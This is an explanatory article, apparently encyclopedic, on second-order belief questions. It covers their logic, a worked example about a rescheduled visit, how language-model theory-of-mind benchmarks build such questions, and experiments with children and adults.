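# Second-order belief questions in dialogue: how they are built, what makes them hard, and where language models fail

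## What a second-order belief question asks

A second-order belief question asks what one person thinks another person thinks, as in "What does David think Kailey thinks?" Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer published the first test of this kind, for children, in 1985. Such tests are part of the study of theory of mind, the ability to ascribe beliefs, wishes and intentions to oneself and to others. Computer scientists later adapted them for small question-answering networks and then for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Many of the newer tests use conversations instead of stories. People in a conversation come and go, whisper, lie and correct themselves, so some know things that others don't, which researchers call information asymmetry.

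A model can ignore what David believes, report what Kailey really thinks, and still answer correctly whenever David is right about her. A test exposes this only if the conversation leaves David wrong about what Kailey thinks. This weakness in the questions bears on much of the evidence about language models.

### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief question, such as "What does Kailey think?", is about one person's view of the world. Logicians write B_a p for "agent a believes that p", a notation set out in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Since p can be any statement, it can itself describe a belief. B_a B_b p means "a believes that b believes that p", and a question about such a nested belief is a second-order belief question. The people it names, in order, form the belief chain. In "David thinks Kailey thinks",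 David is the outer believer and Kailey is the inner believer.

A second-order belief is false when it is wrong about what someone else believes. David has a second-order false belief if he thinks that Kailey believes p and she does not, whether or not p is true. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, use a story in which Sally sees that the milk is now in the pantry, but Anne does not know that Sally has seen it. Anne is therefore wrong about what Sally believes, even though Sally's own belief is true.

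A question about a mistaken belief has to use "think" or "believe" rather than "know", because nobody can know something untrue (in the notation, K_a p implies p).

Having no belief is different from having a wrong one. With ¬ for "not", ¬B_b p means b does not believe p, while B_b ¬p means b believes p is false. A person with consistent beliefs who thinks p is false also does not believe p, but someone who does not believe p may have no view either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zoe, who has no information about whether there is a hen in the yard and so treats both possibilities as open, whereas a person with a wrong belief has ruled out the true one. A person may also never have thought of p. Standard epistemic logic leaves out this third case because it fixes the list of relevant propositions in advance.

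One of the classic stories used to test children, reprinted in *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016), tests for ignorance and false belief separately. Maria tells her brother Sam that she is going to buy chocolate chip cookies at a bake sale. Their mother then tells Sam that the sale has only pumpkin pie. Maria arrives to find only brownies and buys some. On her way home, a mailman asks her whether Sam knows what she bought, and then what Sam thinks they are selling. Maria can answer no to the first question simply because Sam was not there. To answer the second, she has to say what she thinks Sam believes, which is that they are selling chocolate chip cookies.

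### Saturday, Sunday or Monday

A short conversation can have the same structure. Linda is arranging a visit, and she tells David and Kailey together that it is on Saturday. Kailey leaves, and Linda tells David that the visit is now on Sunday. Then David leaves. Kailey comes back, and Linda tells her that the visit has moved again, to Monday. David does not know that Linda and Kailey have spoken. Everyone believes Linda, and no one shares any other news.

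| Question | Answer | In notation | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the visit? | Monday | Monday | Linda's latest plan |
| What does Kailey think? | Monday | B_Kailey (Monday) | The last thing Kailey heard |
| What does David think? | Sunday | B_David (Sunday) | The last thing David heard |
| What does David think Kailey thinks? | Saturday | B_David B_Kailey (Saturday) | The last thing David knows Kailey heard |

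The answers assume that people keep a belief until they get information to the contrary, which Braüner and colleagues call the principle of inertia. David has no sign that Kailey's belief has changed since Saturday, when the date was still common ground, meaning that all three believed it and knew the others did.

Only the last question requires keeping track of both people's beliefs. A respondent who ignores David gives the inner-belief answer, "Monday", which is what Kailey actually believes. A respondent who ignores Kailey answers "Sunday", which is what David believes. Both answers are wrong here. The correct answer is "Saturday", which David thinks is out of date, so he is attributing to Kailey a belief he considers mistaken. Braüner and colleagues found that the best-known second-order stories, all four of them, share this feature, and remarked that apparently no one had discussed it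 in the literature.

The question tests second-order belief because Linda spoke to Kailey privately. If someone had asked it a moment earlier, when David had heard about Sunday but Kailey had not yet come back, the answer would also have been Saturday. But Kailey herself still thought Saturday then, so a respondent who ignored David and gave Kailey's own belief would have answered correctly.

Using three different days also helps show which belief a wrong answer reflects. In Perner and Wimmer's original story, John and Mary each learn separately that an ice-cream van has moved from the park to the church, and John does not know that Mary has heard. When asked where John thinks Mary has gone for her ice cream, a child should say the park. A child who says "the church" may be reporting Mary's belief, John's own belief or the van's actual location, and the answer is the same in all three cases.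 The bake-sale story avoids this ambiguity because Sam believes the sale has pumpkin pie, Maria believes it has brownies, and only the nested belief involves chocolate chip cookies.

However, a respondent can get the Saturday example right through a shortcut that bypasses the nested reasoning. Saturday is also the first day Linda mentions, so always picking the earliest option gives the correct answer. The milk story has the same flaw, because the correct second-order answer is where the milk was at the beginning.

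### Events that change beliefs about beliefs

Nested beliefs differ when some people learn of an event and others don't, or when someone is wrong about who learned of it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists such situations as part of its test design, and most are familiar from ordinary conversation.

The simplest case is when someone leaves and returns. The person who leaves keeps an old belief, and those who stay know this because they watched the person go. Someone who joins late has no old belief. If a fourth friend walks in after Linda's first announcement, David will think that the friend doesn't know the date, so "she doesn't know" is the correct second-order answer. Someone who is present can also miss the announcement. Kailey might be reading her phone at the table and not hear it, while David assumes that she did.

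A private aside changes what the listener believes and what the speaker thinks the listener believes. The excluded person's belief about what the listener thinks is now out of date. When a remark is overheard, even the speaker does not know that the listener has the news. In the second-order version of the Sally-Anne story, Sally peeks through a keyhole while Anne moves her marble. Sally now knows where the marble is, and she also knows that Anne thinks it has left the basket. Anne does not know that Sally saw the move.

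A lie gives the listener a belief that the liar does not share. An honest mistake can create the same false belief, but then the speaker holds it too. Linda would think David was right if she had misread her diary when she told him "Sunday", but wrong if she had lied. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dialogues about white lies, adds an accomplice who knows everything and an observer who knows only the truth, so that one false remark leaves several people with different views of each other.

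A correction repairs only the beliefs of those who hear it. If Linda announces Monday to everyone together, the beliefs at every layer become correct again. If she tells David alone and doesn't mention Kailey, his own belief becomes Monday, but his belief about Kailey stays at Saturday. A partial repair can even create a new error. If Linda tells David only that "Kailey has the new date", David, who thinks the new date is Sunday, will conclude that Kailey thinks it is Sunday too.

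Finally, people infer beliefs from reactions. If David sees Kailey cheerfully cancel her Monday appointments, he may work out that she has heard something. Written tests mostly leave this out. Liu and colleagues deliberately keep descriptions of body language and emotion out of their dialogues so that a model has to rely on the spoken words, and You and colleagues say their formal scheme does not yet cover beliefs inferred from indirect cues.

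### Four statements that sound alike

"Not" can attach to either layer of belief or both, so a pair of people and one proposition give four second-order statements. Liu and colleagues use "is unaware of" loosely, for anyone who does not believe the proposition.

| Statement | In notation | A case |
|---|---|---|
| X thinks Y believes p | B_X B_Y p | David thinks Kailey believes the visit is on Saturday |
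| X thinks Y is unaware of p | B_X ¬B_Y p | David thinks Kailey is unaware of the move to Sunday |
| X is unaware that Y believes p | ¬B_X B_Y p | David is unaware that Kailey believes the visit is on Monday |
| X is unaware that Y is unaware of p | ¬B_X ¬B_Y p | David wrongly assumes that Linda phoned Kailey about Sunday, and so misses that she has not heard |

"David thinks Kailey is unaware of the move" means that David has a definite opinion about Kailey, whereas "David is unaware that Kailey believes it is Monday" means only that he doesn't know she has this belief.

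Liu and colleagues turn the four forms into multiple-choice options. When a dialogue supports "X thinks Y thinks p", that option is right and the other three are wrong. But more than one of the formulas can be true at once. If David's beliefs are consistent and he thinks that Kailey believes in Saturday, then he does not think that she fails to believe in it, which is the last formula in the table. The English wording makes that option wrong, because calling David unaware that Kailey is unaware of something implies that she really is unaware of it.

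That implication holds in a second-order false belief. At the end of the example, Kailey no longer believes it is Saturday, and David has missed this, so "David thinks Kailey believes it is Saturday" and "David is unaware that Kailey does not believe it is Saturday" are both true. The four options are therefore mutually exclusive only when the outer believer is right about what the inner one believes. In those dialogues, a respondent who can see that Y believes p can eliminate two of the four options without knowing anything about X.

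### Loops in the chain, and how to count its layers

*FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a test made of scripted group conversations, divides second-order questions into cyclic and acyclic ones. A cyclic question is about what one character thinks a second character believes about the first. The paper's example is what Linda thinks Kailey believes about the breed of Linda's dog. If the question is instead about what David thinks Kailey believes about Linda's dog, it is acyclic, because it involves three different people and a respondent has one more character to keep apart. In the visit example, "What does David think Kailey thinks about Linda's plans?" is acyclic.

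The term "cyclic" also has another use. For You and colleagues, the belief chain in a cyclic question returns to an earlier believer, as in "A believes that B believes that A believes something", which has three layers of belief. The cyclic questions of Kim and colleagues have only two layers, and they count as cyclic because B's belief is about something related to A.

Counting layers also causes trouble. Most authors define a question's nesting depth as the number of believers it names. A question about the fact has order zero, "What does Kailey think?" has order one, and "What does David think Kailey thinks?" has order two. Wu, He and colleagues (2023) count this way in *HI-TOM* and give "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks that Isabella searches for the milk?" as a third-order example.

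The other convention also counts the respondent as a level. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, start from the mental state of whoever is taking the test, so an inference about one other person is already second-order. The question about David and Kailey would be third-order by this count. Subtracting one does not always convert their levels to the first convention. You and colleagues went through the 70 belief and feeling statements in that test and found that its levels count every mental-state verb, including verbs that stand side by side instead of one inside another. The statements at its top two levels, five and six, have three or four nested layers.

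Of the seven earlier tests that You and colleagues tabulate, five determine a question's order by nesting depth, and only the one by Street and colleagues includes the respondent in the count. Even an accurate count of the layers in a question's wording can overstate the reasoning required, because a single event may settle several layers at once. The number of different events needed to answer the question is what You and colleagues call its effective order.

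### A reader who knows more than any speaker

In the usual test, a model receives the whole transcript and then a question about it. It reads what Linda told David while Kailey was out, and what she told Kailey while David was out. Kim and colleagues describe the model as an omniscient observer. They rely on its full view of the conversation to meet a requirement from psychology that a valid test must keep the respondent's own view distinct from the view of the person the question is about. If the two views are the same, the respondent may answer correctly just by reporting what it believes to be true.

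By that standard, "What does Kailey think?" is a poor question to end the visit example with, because Kailey thinks Monday, as does anyone who has read the whole transcript. "What does David think?" is better, since a reader has to set Monday aside to answer it. The question about what David thinks Kailey thinks demands more, because the reader has to set aside the true date, David's own date and Kailey's actual belief, all of which are in the text.

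An assistant that works for several people faces a similar problem in practice. You et al. point to the growing use of language models in exchanges where people share information selectively and form diverging views of one another. Suppose Linda's assistant sees David write that he will let Kailey know about the change. From a record of who believes which date, the assistant can tell that David needs to hear about Monday. But it also has to track what David thinks Kailey believes to see why he is writing to her and that he is about to replace her correct date with an outdated one.

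## How the answer is worked out, and why an extra layer can make it harder

To work out what David thinks Kailey thinks, a reader needs to know who heard each announcement and who knows who heard it. The table shows both for Linda's three announcements.

| Linda's announcement | Who hears it | Who knows they heard it | David thinks | Kailey thinks | David thinks Kailey thinks | Kailey thinks David thinks |
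|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saturday" | David and Kailey | All three | Saturday | Saturday | Saturday | Saturday |
| "Sunday" | David | Linda and David | Sunday | Saturday | Saturday | Saturday |
| "Monday" | Kailey | Linda and Kailey | Sunday | Monday | Saturday | Saturday |

The arrivals and departures determine who hears what, although they don't themselves change the date anyone believes. David watches Kailey leave, so he knows that she misses "Sunday", but he has gone by the time she returns and doesn't know that she hears "Monday".

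The final entry in the last column depends on Linda's exact words. Suppose she says only "Monday". Kailey then has no reason to think David has heard anything since Saturday. If Linda instead said the visit had moved "again", Kailey could infer that there was a date in between and that David might know it.

The principle of inertia, that beliefs persist until news arrives, doesn't fully explain the second row, because David has just received news. Braüner and colleagues noticed the same gap in the Sally-Anne story, where Anne is with the marble the whole time. They concluded that Anne herself applies the principle when she assumes that Sally, having seen nothing, still believes what she believed before. David makes the same assumption about Kailey, so the reader has to solve a first-order problem about Kailey using only David's information.

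When everyone present hears each announcement openly and nobody absent suspects anything, the answer to a question of any depth is the last announcement that everyone in the belief chain heard together. For David and Kailey, that is "Saturday". The order of the names doesn't affect the answer, so a respondent who confuses "David thinks Kailey thinks" with "Kailey thinks David thinks" still answers correctly. The order can matter when someone eavesdrops. If Kailey had secretly listened at the door when Linda said "Sunday", she would think that David thinks Sunday, while David would still think that she thinks Saturday.

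### Worlds and arrows

Epistemic logic gives the same derivation in a form that also covers eavesdropping and suspicion. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) describe the method in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. A model contains possible worlds, each with its own facts, and an accessibility relation for each person, which is a set of arrows between worlds. David's arrows from a world lead to the worlds he considers possible there, and he believes p in that world if p is true in all of them. To evaluate B_David B_Kailey p (David believes that Kailey believes p), a reader follows David's arrows first and then Kailey's.

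Before Linda speaks, there are three possible worlds, one for each date, and David and Kailey cannot tell which is the actual one. Her first announcement is public, so it rules out the Sunday and Monday worlds for everyone. One Saturday world remains, and everyone's arrow loops back to it because it is the only world they consider possible.

Deleting worlds is not enough to model a private announcement, because the model must still represent Kailey's view. In *The logic of public announcements, common knowledge, and private suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999) developed a logic whose formal language includes such announcements as actions. In the version that van de Pol and colleagues use, arrows connect possible events as well as worlds. When Linda tells David "Sunday", there are two possible events: Linda changes the plan and tells David, or nothing happens. Linda's and David's arrows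 from the first event loop back to it, while Kailey's leads to the second.

The update then pairs every world with every event that could happen in it. A person has an arrow from one pair to another only if they had an arrow between the two worlds and one between the two events. The number of worlds grows from one to two after the first private announcement, and to four after the second.

| World | Date of the visit | Linda's arrow leads to | David's arrow leads to | Kailey's arrow leads to |
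|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | Monday | w1 | w2 | w3 |
| w2 | Sunday | w2 | w2 | w4 |
| w3 | Monday | w3 | w4 | w3 |
| w4 | Saturday | w4 | w4 | w4 |

David's arrow leads from w1 to w2, and Kailey's arrow leads from w2 to w4, where the visit is on Saturday. Skipping David's step gives the inner-belief answer, Monday, because Kailey's arrow leads from w1 to w3. The visit is on Monday in both w1 and w3, but David's beliefs differ between them. In w3, the world as Kailey imagines it, David has never heard about Sunday.

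Linda's plan changes in this example, so each update can rewrite the date. Corrections are harder to model. Suppose the visit had been on Sunday all along and Linda had misspoken. Only a Saturday world is left after her first announcement, so deleting every world where "Sunday" is false would leave David with no worlds. By the definition of belief, he would then believe everything, including contradictions. One remedy, described in van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge's (2020) survey of research on lying, *Editors' Review and Introduction*, is for listeners to ignore announcements that contradict a firm belief. That keeps beliefs consistent but doesn't suit ordinary conversation, where people often accept corrections. Modelling a correction requires ranking worlds by plausibility, so that David can fall back on one he had thought unlikely.

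### The rules for belief

Logicians commonly require belief to satisfy four axioms, which together give the system KD45 its name:

- K: someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q.
- D: nobody believes both p and not-p.
- 4: someone who believes p believes that they believe it.
- 5: someone who does not believe p believes that they do not.

The 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi is a standard source on logics of knowledge and belief. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites it when checking a method for language models against one of these logics, KD45. KD45 allows for false beliefs because it leaves out the axiom that whatever a person believes is true.

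Real people are less consistent than the axioms require, and less aware of their own minds. The axioms define a correct answer without describing how anyone reaches it. They also don't relate one person's beliefs to another's. If Kailey believes the visit is on Monday, nothing follows about what David thinks she believes, so a reader can work that out only from the events of the conversation.

### How the bookkeeping grows

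The axioms simplify chains that name the same person twice in a row. For example, "David thinks that David thinks it is Sunday" is equivalent to "David thinks it is Sunday". By axiom 4, if David believes it is Sunday, he believes that he believes it. Conversely, if he did not believe it was Sunday, then by axiom 5 he would believe that he did not, and by axiom D he could not also believe that he did.

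A conversation with n speakers has n(n−1)^(k−1) possible chains of depth k, because the first name can be any of the n speakers and each later name can be anyone except the one just before it. Four speakers give 4 chains of depth one, 12 of depth two and 36 of depth three. Each chain can have a different answer, and the answers can change whenever somebody speaks.

A private remark changes only the chains made up entirely of people who heard it. If three of the four speakers openly share a remark and the fourth suspects nothing, it changes 3 of the 4 chains of depth one, 6 of the 12 of depth two and 12 of the 36 of depth three. Deeper questions therefore tend to have older answers, such as "Saturday" rather than "Sunday" or "Monday".

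Nobody has to keep all these answers ready, however, because a question is about only one chain. Van de Pol and colleagues studied what makes the general problem hard for a computer. The problem is to decide whether a statement about beliefs is true after a given sequence of updates to a starting model. They proved it PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves every case of it quickly.

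The problem is hard even with one person and one layer of belief, so limiting the nesting depth does not help. It becomes manageable if both the number of updates and the number of possible events in each are limited. With u updates of at most e events each, the final model has at most e^u times as many worlds as the first. In the visit example, two private announcements of two events each reach that limit, turning one world into 2² = 4. Ten such announcements could produce 1,024 worlds. Once the model is built, following one more arrow takes little extra computation.

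Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the computational difficulty comes from reasoning about change, not from nesting. But they warn that computational difficulty is not the same as difficulty for a person, who may struggle with nested beliefs for other reasons, such as limited working memory. Their proofs also concern the worst case, and most conversations are far simpler.

### When nesting costs nothing

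If David and Kailey had been in the room for all three announcements, the final model would have one world, with the visit on Monday and every arrow looping back to it. When the date is common ground like this, a question with ten layers has the same answer as a question about the date itself, so nesting adds no work.

Common ground requires more than everyone knowing the same thing. In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, Clark and Marshall imagine Ann and Bob reading in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races*. Bob later sees in the late edition that the film has been corrected to *Monkey Business*, and circles the correction in red. Ann then finds the paper and recognises his mark, but Bob can't know that she has seen it. If she asks him about "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*.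 Both know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows, but she can't count on him to know that she knows.

In further versions of the story, one with a secretly observed pencil mark and another with a mirror, the misunderstanding arises one layer higher each time. Clark and Marshall argue that this can go on forever. Ann would seem to need to check an endless list of assurances, each taking some time, yet people choose phrases like "the movie" within seconds.

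They consider two solutions. With a truncation heuristic, Ann checks only the first few layers and accepts an occasional misunderstanding. With a copresence heuristic, she looks for a single event that supports every layer, such as reading the correction together with Bob. In their main example, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other look at it. If Ann assumes that Bob is attentive and rational, she can infer that he knows about the candle, that he knows she knows, and so on. She only has to remember that they mutually know about the candle, and can work out any layer when she needs it.

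Clark and Marshall think people usually rely on copresence. They doubt that people routinely check statements with four layers of knowledge. Their better argument is that checking each layer separately would be pointless, because the best evidence Ann could have for the third layer, that she and Bob read the correction together, also supports every other layer.

This explains why most conversation feels easy, but it helps little once people have heard different things. David and Kailey were never together when "Sunday" or "Monday" was announced, so David has to go back to the last announcement they both heard and remember what Kailey has missed since. Clark and Marshall accept that people may sometimes reason layer by layer. They report that people given scenarios like Ann and Bob's appeared to do so, and had more trouble as the scenarios grew more complex.

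People can also be wrong about what is common ground. For example, David might assume that Kailey heard an announcement she missed. Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, allow for such mistakes by defining common ground as what each speaker believes the two of them share. They also assume that people work out higher layers only when they need them, which takes time and can go wrong.

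### Two gaps that a good question needs

In the visit example, Kailey's actual belief is the wrong answer because she got her news privately, and so is David's own belief, because Linda told him about Sunday. If she hadn't, he would think the visit was on Saturday, and a respondent who ignored Kailey and gave David's own belief would be right.

David's gap is the subject of Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2020), in *Being Deceived*. They call the outdated belief he attributes to Kailey an inner first-order false belief, and argue that the information asymmetry it creates plays an important role in the design of the four best-known children's stories. The stories themselves differ in two other ways:

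| | Something in the world changes | Only beliefs change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither character is deceived | Ice-cream van | Bake sale |
| One character is deceived | Sally-Anne with the keyhole | A child secretly finds out about a birthday present |

The visit story belongs with the ice-cream van story because the plan changes and David and Kailey each think the other still holds the same outdated belief. Swapping the two names changes the answer only in the bottom-row stories, so only those stories can catch a respondent who ignores the order of the names in the chain. All four stories have the same nesting depth, but van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that the ice-cream story was by far the hardest for children with autism.

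### Four possible sources of difficulty

An extra layer might make a question harder for at least four reasons, which predict different patterns of error.

| Possible source | Where errors should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of a belief about a belief | Even in short dialogues with few people | Acquiring the concept, which should help at greater depths too |
| Holding several perspectives at once | Where more people have different views | A written record of each person's view |
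| Picking the right event | Where there are more announcements with different audiences | A list of who heard each announcement |
| Parsing the embedded sentence | In other embedded sentences too, such as "David said Kailey said" | Asking about the same belief in simpler words |

Braüner and colleagues defend the conceptual explanation. Their formal proof for the second-order Sally-Anne task contains the proof for the first-order task, but extending one to the other takes an additional rule for reasoning about the contents of a belief. They take this as a sign that a child has to start treating beliefs as objects that can go inside other beliefs. Since the rule can be applied repeatedly, they suspect that a child who masters two layers has nothing new to learn for three or four, though more layers would still require more memory. The argument depends partly on the choice of logic. Their first-order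 proof treats "Sally believes" as part of an unanalysed statement, whereas the possible-worlds account already represents the first layer of belief with an arrow, and a second layer adds another arrow of the same kind.

If the difficulty comes from keeping track of several perspectives, the number of conflicting views should matter more than the number of layers. In the visit example, adding a fourth person who has a different date in mind should make the same question harder, while adding a third layer that matches the second should make little difference.

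Picking the right event could be difficult even for a reader who remembers perfectly who believes what. The reader has to find the last announcement that David and Kailey shared and pass over two later ones, so wrong answers should usually be dates that Linda mentioned. This explanation best fits van de Pol and colleagues' finding that the number of updates matters and the nesting depth does not, although their result is about computation.

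A respondent who misreads the sentence might drop "David thinks" and answer "What does Kailey think?" instead. Asking which date David expects to find in Kailey's diary would avoid putting one "thinks" inside another but still require the same nested belief. Clark and Marshall doubted that grammar was the only problem, because they also found the content of such sentences hard to keep track of. The difficulty may have more than one source. In *Second-Order False Beliefs and Linguistic Recursion in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Polyanskaya, Eigsti and colleagues, 2021), training in recursive phrases and training in working memory both improved children's second-order performance.

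A wrong answer of "Monday" can have several causes. The respondent may lack the concept, have dropped the outer clause or have picked the latest announcement. The respondent may also be capable of nested reasoning but not use it. A computational modelling study, *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, similarly attributes children's mistakes to choosing a first-order strategy. Separating these explanations requires pairs of tests that differ in one respect, such as the same dialogue with and without a list of who heard each announcement.

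## Experiments with children and adults

Perner and Wimmer told children aged five to ten a story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary find the van in the park, but Mary has no money, so she goes home to get some. While she is away, the driver tells John that he is moving the van to the church. On his way there, the driver passes Mary's house and tells her too, but John doesn't know this. John later goes to Mary's house, and her mother says she has gone to buy an ice cream. The children then had to say where John thinks Mary has gone.

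The right answer is the park, so a child who gives the inner-belief answer, "the church", is wrong. A child who has lost track of the story may also answer wrongly, so experimenters need control questions to tell the two apart. If a child knows that Mary has heard about the church and that John is unaware of this, the child has all the facts the answer requires, and forgetting does not explain the error.

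*A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* (Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, 1994) puts the usual age for passing second-order false-belief tests at six or seven. Children pass first-order tests at about four. Perner explained the gap as a conceptual change, in which children have to discover that a belief can be about another belief. On that view, making the story easier should do little for a child who has not yet discovered this.

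### A puppy in the basement

Sullivan, Zaitchik and Tager-Flusberg made the story easier in 1994. In their version, Peter hopes for a puppy for his birthday. His mother has hidden one in the basement, but she tells him she has bought him a toy because she wants to surprise him. Peter goes down to fetch his roller skates and finds the puppy without his mother seeing.

The experimenter asks three control questions during the story: what Peter's mother really got him, whether Peter knows that she got him a puppy, and whether she knows that he saw it. The last question also checks that the child can understand a sentence with one clause inside another. Later, Peter's grandmother phones his mother and asks whether Peter knows what he is getting, and then what he thinks he is getting. The child has to supply the mother's replies.

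This story has fewer characters, places and events than the one about the van. Just before the final question, the experimenter reminds the child that the mother does not know what Peter saw. The question also does not put one "thinks" inside another. The preschoolers were between four years one month and five years three months old, and almost half of them answered correctly and could explain why.

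Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan then gave the simpler stories to 12 autistic people and 12 people with intellectual disabilities, all of whom had passed a first-order test. Seven of the autistic participants and eight of those with intellectual disabilities answered the false-belief question correctly in both stories. In an earlier study by Simon Baron-Cohen, none of ten autistic participants who had passed a first-order test could answer the question about the van. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan concluded that second-order questions are harder because there is more information to process, and that answering them requires no new concept.

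The results show that the original test underestimated many children. They are weaker evidence of why it did, because the researchers changed several things at once. One change was to add a lie, which may itself draw attention to what the liar wants someone to believe. In Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan's study, participants most often explained a correct answer by saying that the mother wanted to surprise Peter, or by giving a similar reason from the second story. None of them explained an answer by stating what one person believed about another's belief.

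The control question about what Peter knows is especially important in this story. A child who forgot the scene in the basement would think that Peter still expected a toy, and so would give the correct final answer, "a toy", without considering the mother's view.

### Memory span and embedded clauses

If working memory load makes second-order questions hard, children with better working memory should do better on them. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, found only two earlier studies of this in typically developing children, with conflicting results. After excluding the 11 youngest recruits, who scored very low on everything, they studied 89 Turkish-speaking children in Ankara, 41 aged from four and a half to six and a half and 48 aged from six and a half to almost nine.

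Each child heard a version of the puppy story and one about a chocolate bar. In the second story, Murat leaves the chocolate in a drawer. Ayla moves it to a toy chest, unaware that Murat is watching through the window. The question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look for it. The experimenter repeated the main points and the control questions up to three times, until the child answered the controls correctly. Fourteen of the 41 younger children and 28 of the 48 older ones then got the second-order question right in both stories.

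Three other tasks measured abilities that might explain these scores:

- **Syntactic recursion.** The child had to pick out the picture showing, for example, "a sheep that is pushing a monkey that is pushing a sheep". Arslan and colleagues chose relative clauses because they have the nested structure of a second-order belief but say nothing about what anyone thinks.
- **Simple memory span.** The child repeated lists of words in order.
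- **Complex memory span.** The child judged whether sentences such as "Bananas ride bicycles" were true, while remembering the last word of each and reciting those words in reverse order.

The researchers scored the children's explanations separately from their answers. The table gives the effect of each kind of memory span on the two scores, with age taken into account. A positive number means that children with a longer span tended to score higher, and a p-value below .05 is usually considered statistically significant.

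| Score | Age group | Simple span | Complex span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Younger | 0.39 (p = .33) | 2.16 (p = .008) |
| Answers | Older | 0.08 (p = .83) | 0.27 (p = .41) |
| Explanations | Younger | 1.12 (p = .02) | 1.91 (p < .001) |
| Explanations | Older | −0.05 (p = .88) | 0.79 (p = .02) |

Complex span was the main predictor. It did not predict the older children's answers, probably because most of them did well and their answers varied little. Syntactic recursion correlated with the younger children's answers (0.33), but the correlation fell to zero once the researchers controlled for complex span. Complex span still correlated with their answers (0.41) after the researchers controlled for syntax.

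The effects are on a logarithmic scale, so 2.16 means that one extra point of complex span multiplied a younger child's odds of a higher score by almost nine. That estimate is very imprecise. Given its standard error, the multiplier could be anywhere from about two to about forty, and only nine of the 41 younger children scored above zero on complex span.

### One step at a time, or a missing concept?

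Arslan and colleagues explain the result with what they call the serial processing bottleneck. Working memory, on this account, holds only one chunk of information at a time, so a child has to take a nested belief apart and deal with the pieces in order. For the chocolate bar, the steps might be:

1. Murat knows that the chocolate is in the toy chest.
2. Ayla does not know that he knows.
3. Ayla knows that he left it in the drawer.
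4. Ayla therefore thinks he will look in the drawer.

Each step contains at most one belief or piece of knowledge inside another. But the child has to remember each result for later, and can forget it or retrieve the wrong one. With practice, the steps merge into a single rule: if Ayla did not notice Murat watching, she thinks he still believes that the chocolate is where he left it. The complex span task, like the story, requires the child to remember information while working something else out, whereas repeating a list of words requires only remembering.

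The complex span task tests the ability to suppress a response as well as memory. In Turkish, the verb usually comes last and has a different ending when negated, so a child who rejected "Bananas ride bicycles" had to remember "ride" and suppress "don't ride". Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that this extra demand may account for part of the result. Second-order questions also require children to hold back an obvious answer, such as where the chocolate really is. The link could therefore reflect self-control as much as serial processing. A correlation measured at one point in time also cannot show which ability helps the other to develop.

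Experiments with adults give the load explanation some independent support, since adults already have the concept. In a study by McKinnon and Moscovitch, as described by Arslan and colleagues, young adults answered questions about other people's beliefs while performing a demanding memory task. They did significantly worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones, but this difference did not appear without the memory task.

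A simpler test shows that children can fail even when the story is very short. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, told 129 children aged about three to seven that Max puts something, such as his marble, into a box and goes away. The experimenter moves it to another box before Max returns. The children had to say how Max would answer if someone asked him where it is, and how he would answer if asked whether he knows where it is.

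The correct answer to the first question is the original box. The correct answer to the second is "Yes, I know", because Max doesn't know that anything has changed. Each child heard two such stories. Twenty-seven children got the first question wrong both times. Seventy got it right at least once but got the second question wrong both times, and the remaining 32 got each question right at least once. The three groups had average ages of about four and a quarter, five and a half, and just over six.

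The 70 children in the middle group could predict what Max would say about the box, but they expected him to say that he did not know where his marble was. Guessing does not explain this, because the second question had two possible answers and only about a quarter of guessers would get it wrong twice. Of the 102 children who passed the first question, 70 got the second one wrong both times. They seem to have reported that Max does not know where the marble is, rather than what Max thinks. This error is similar to an inner-belief answer, although Max is the only person in the belief chain.

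Memory for the story is also an unlikely cause. Both questions followed the same few events, and the children answered 96% of the memory and reality questions correctly. This favours the view that some children have not yet understood that a person can be wrong about a state of mind. A processing account could still explain the results if children can follow the extra step but do not think to take it. The two explanations are also compatible, and Arslan and colleagues themselves suggest that better memory strategies may help children acquire the concept. Load clearly affects performance, but the length or complexity of a story does not easily explain the results with Max.

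Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, argue that research has concentrated on whether people have such concepts and neglected how well they use them, which is the main issue for adults.

### How many layers can adults follow?

In 1998 Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall introduced a test in which adults listened to stories about several characters and then answered questions about the characters' thoughts and feelings at increasing nesting depths. Other questions tested only their memory. Studies using versions of this test found that performance dropped sharply after four levels.

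O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, suspected that the questions were at fault. They examined an updated set and found that 7 of the 50 questions about mental states had no answer in the story. Another 13 only appeared to be deeply nested. One of these, meant to have four levels, asked what Simon imagined about Betty's wish to marry Edward, Edward's wish to marry Susan, and Jim's wish to have married her. The question joins three separate wishes, so no part of it has more than two levels.

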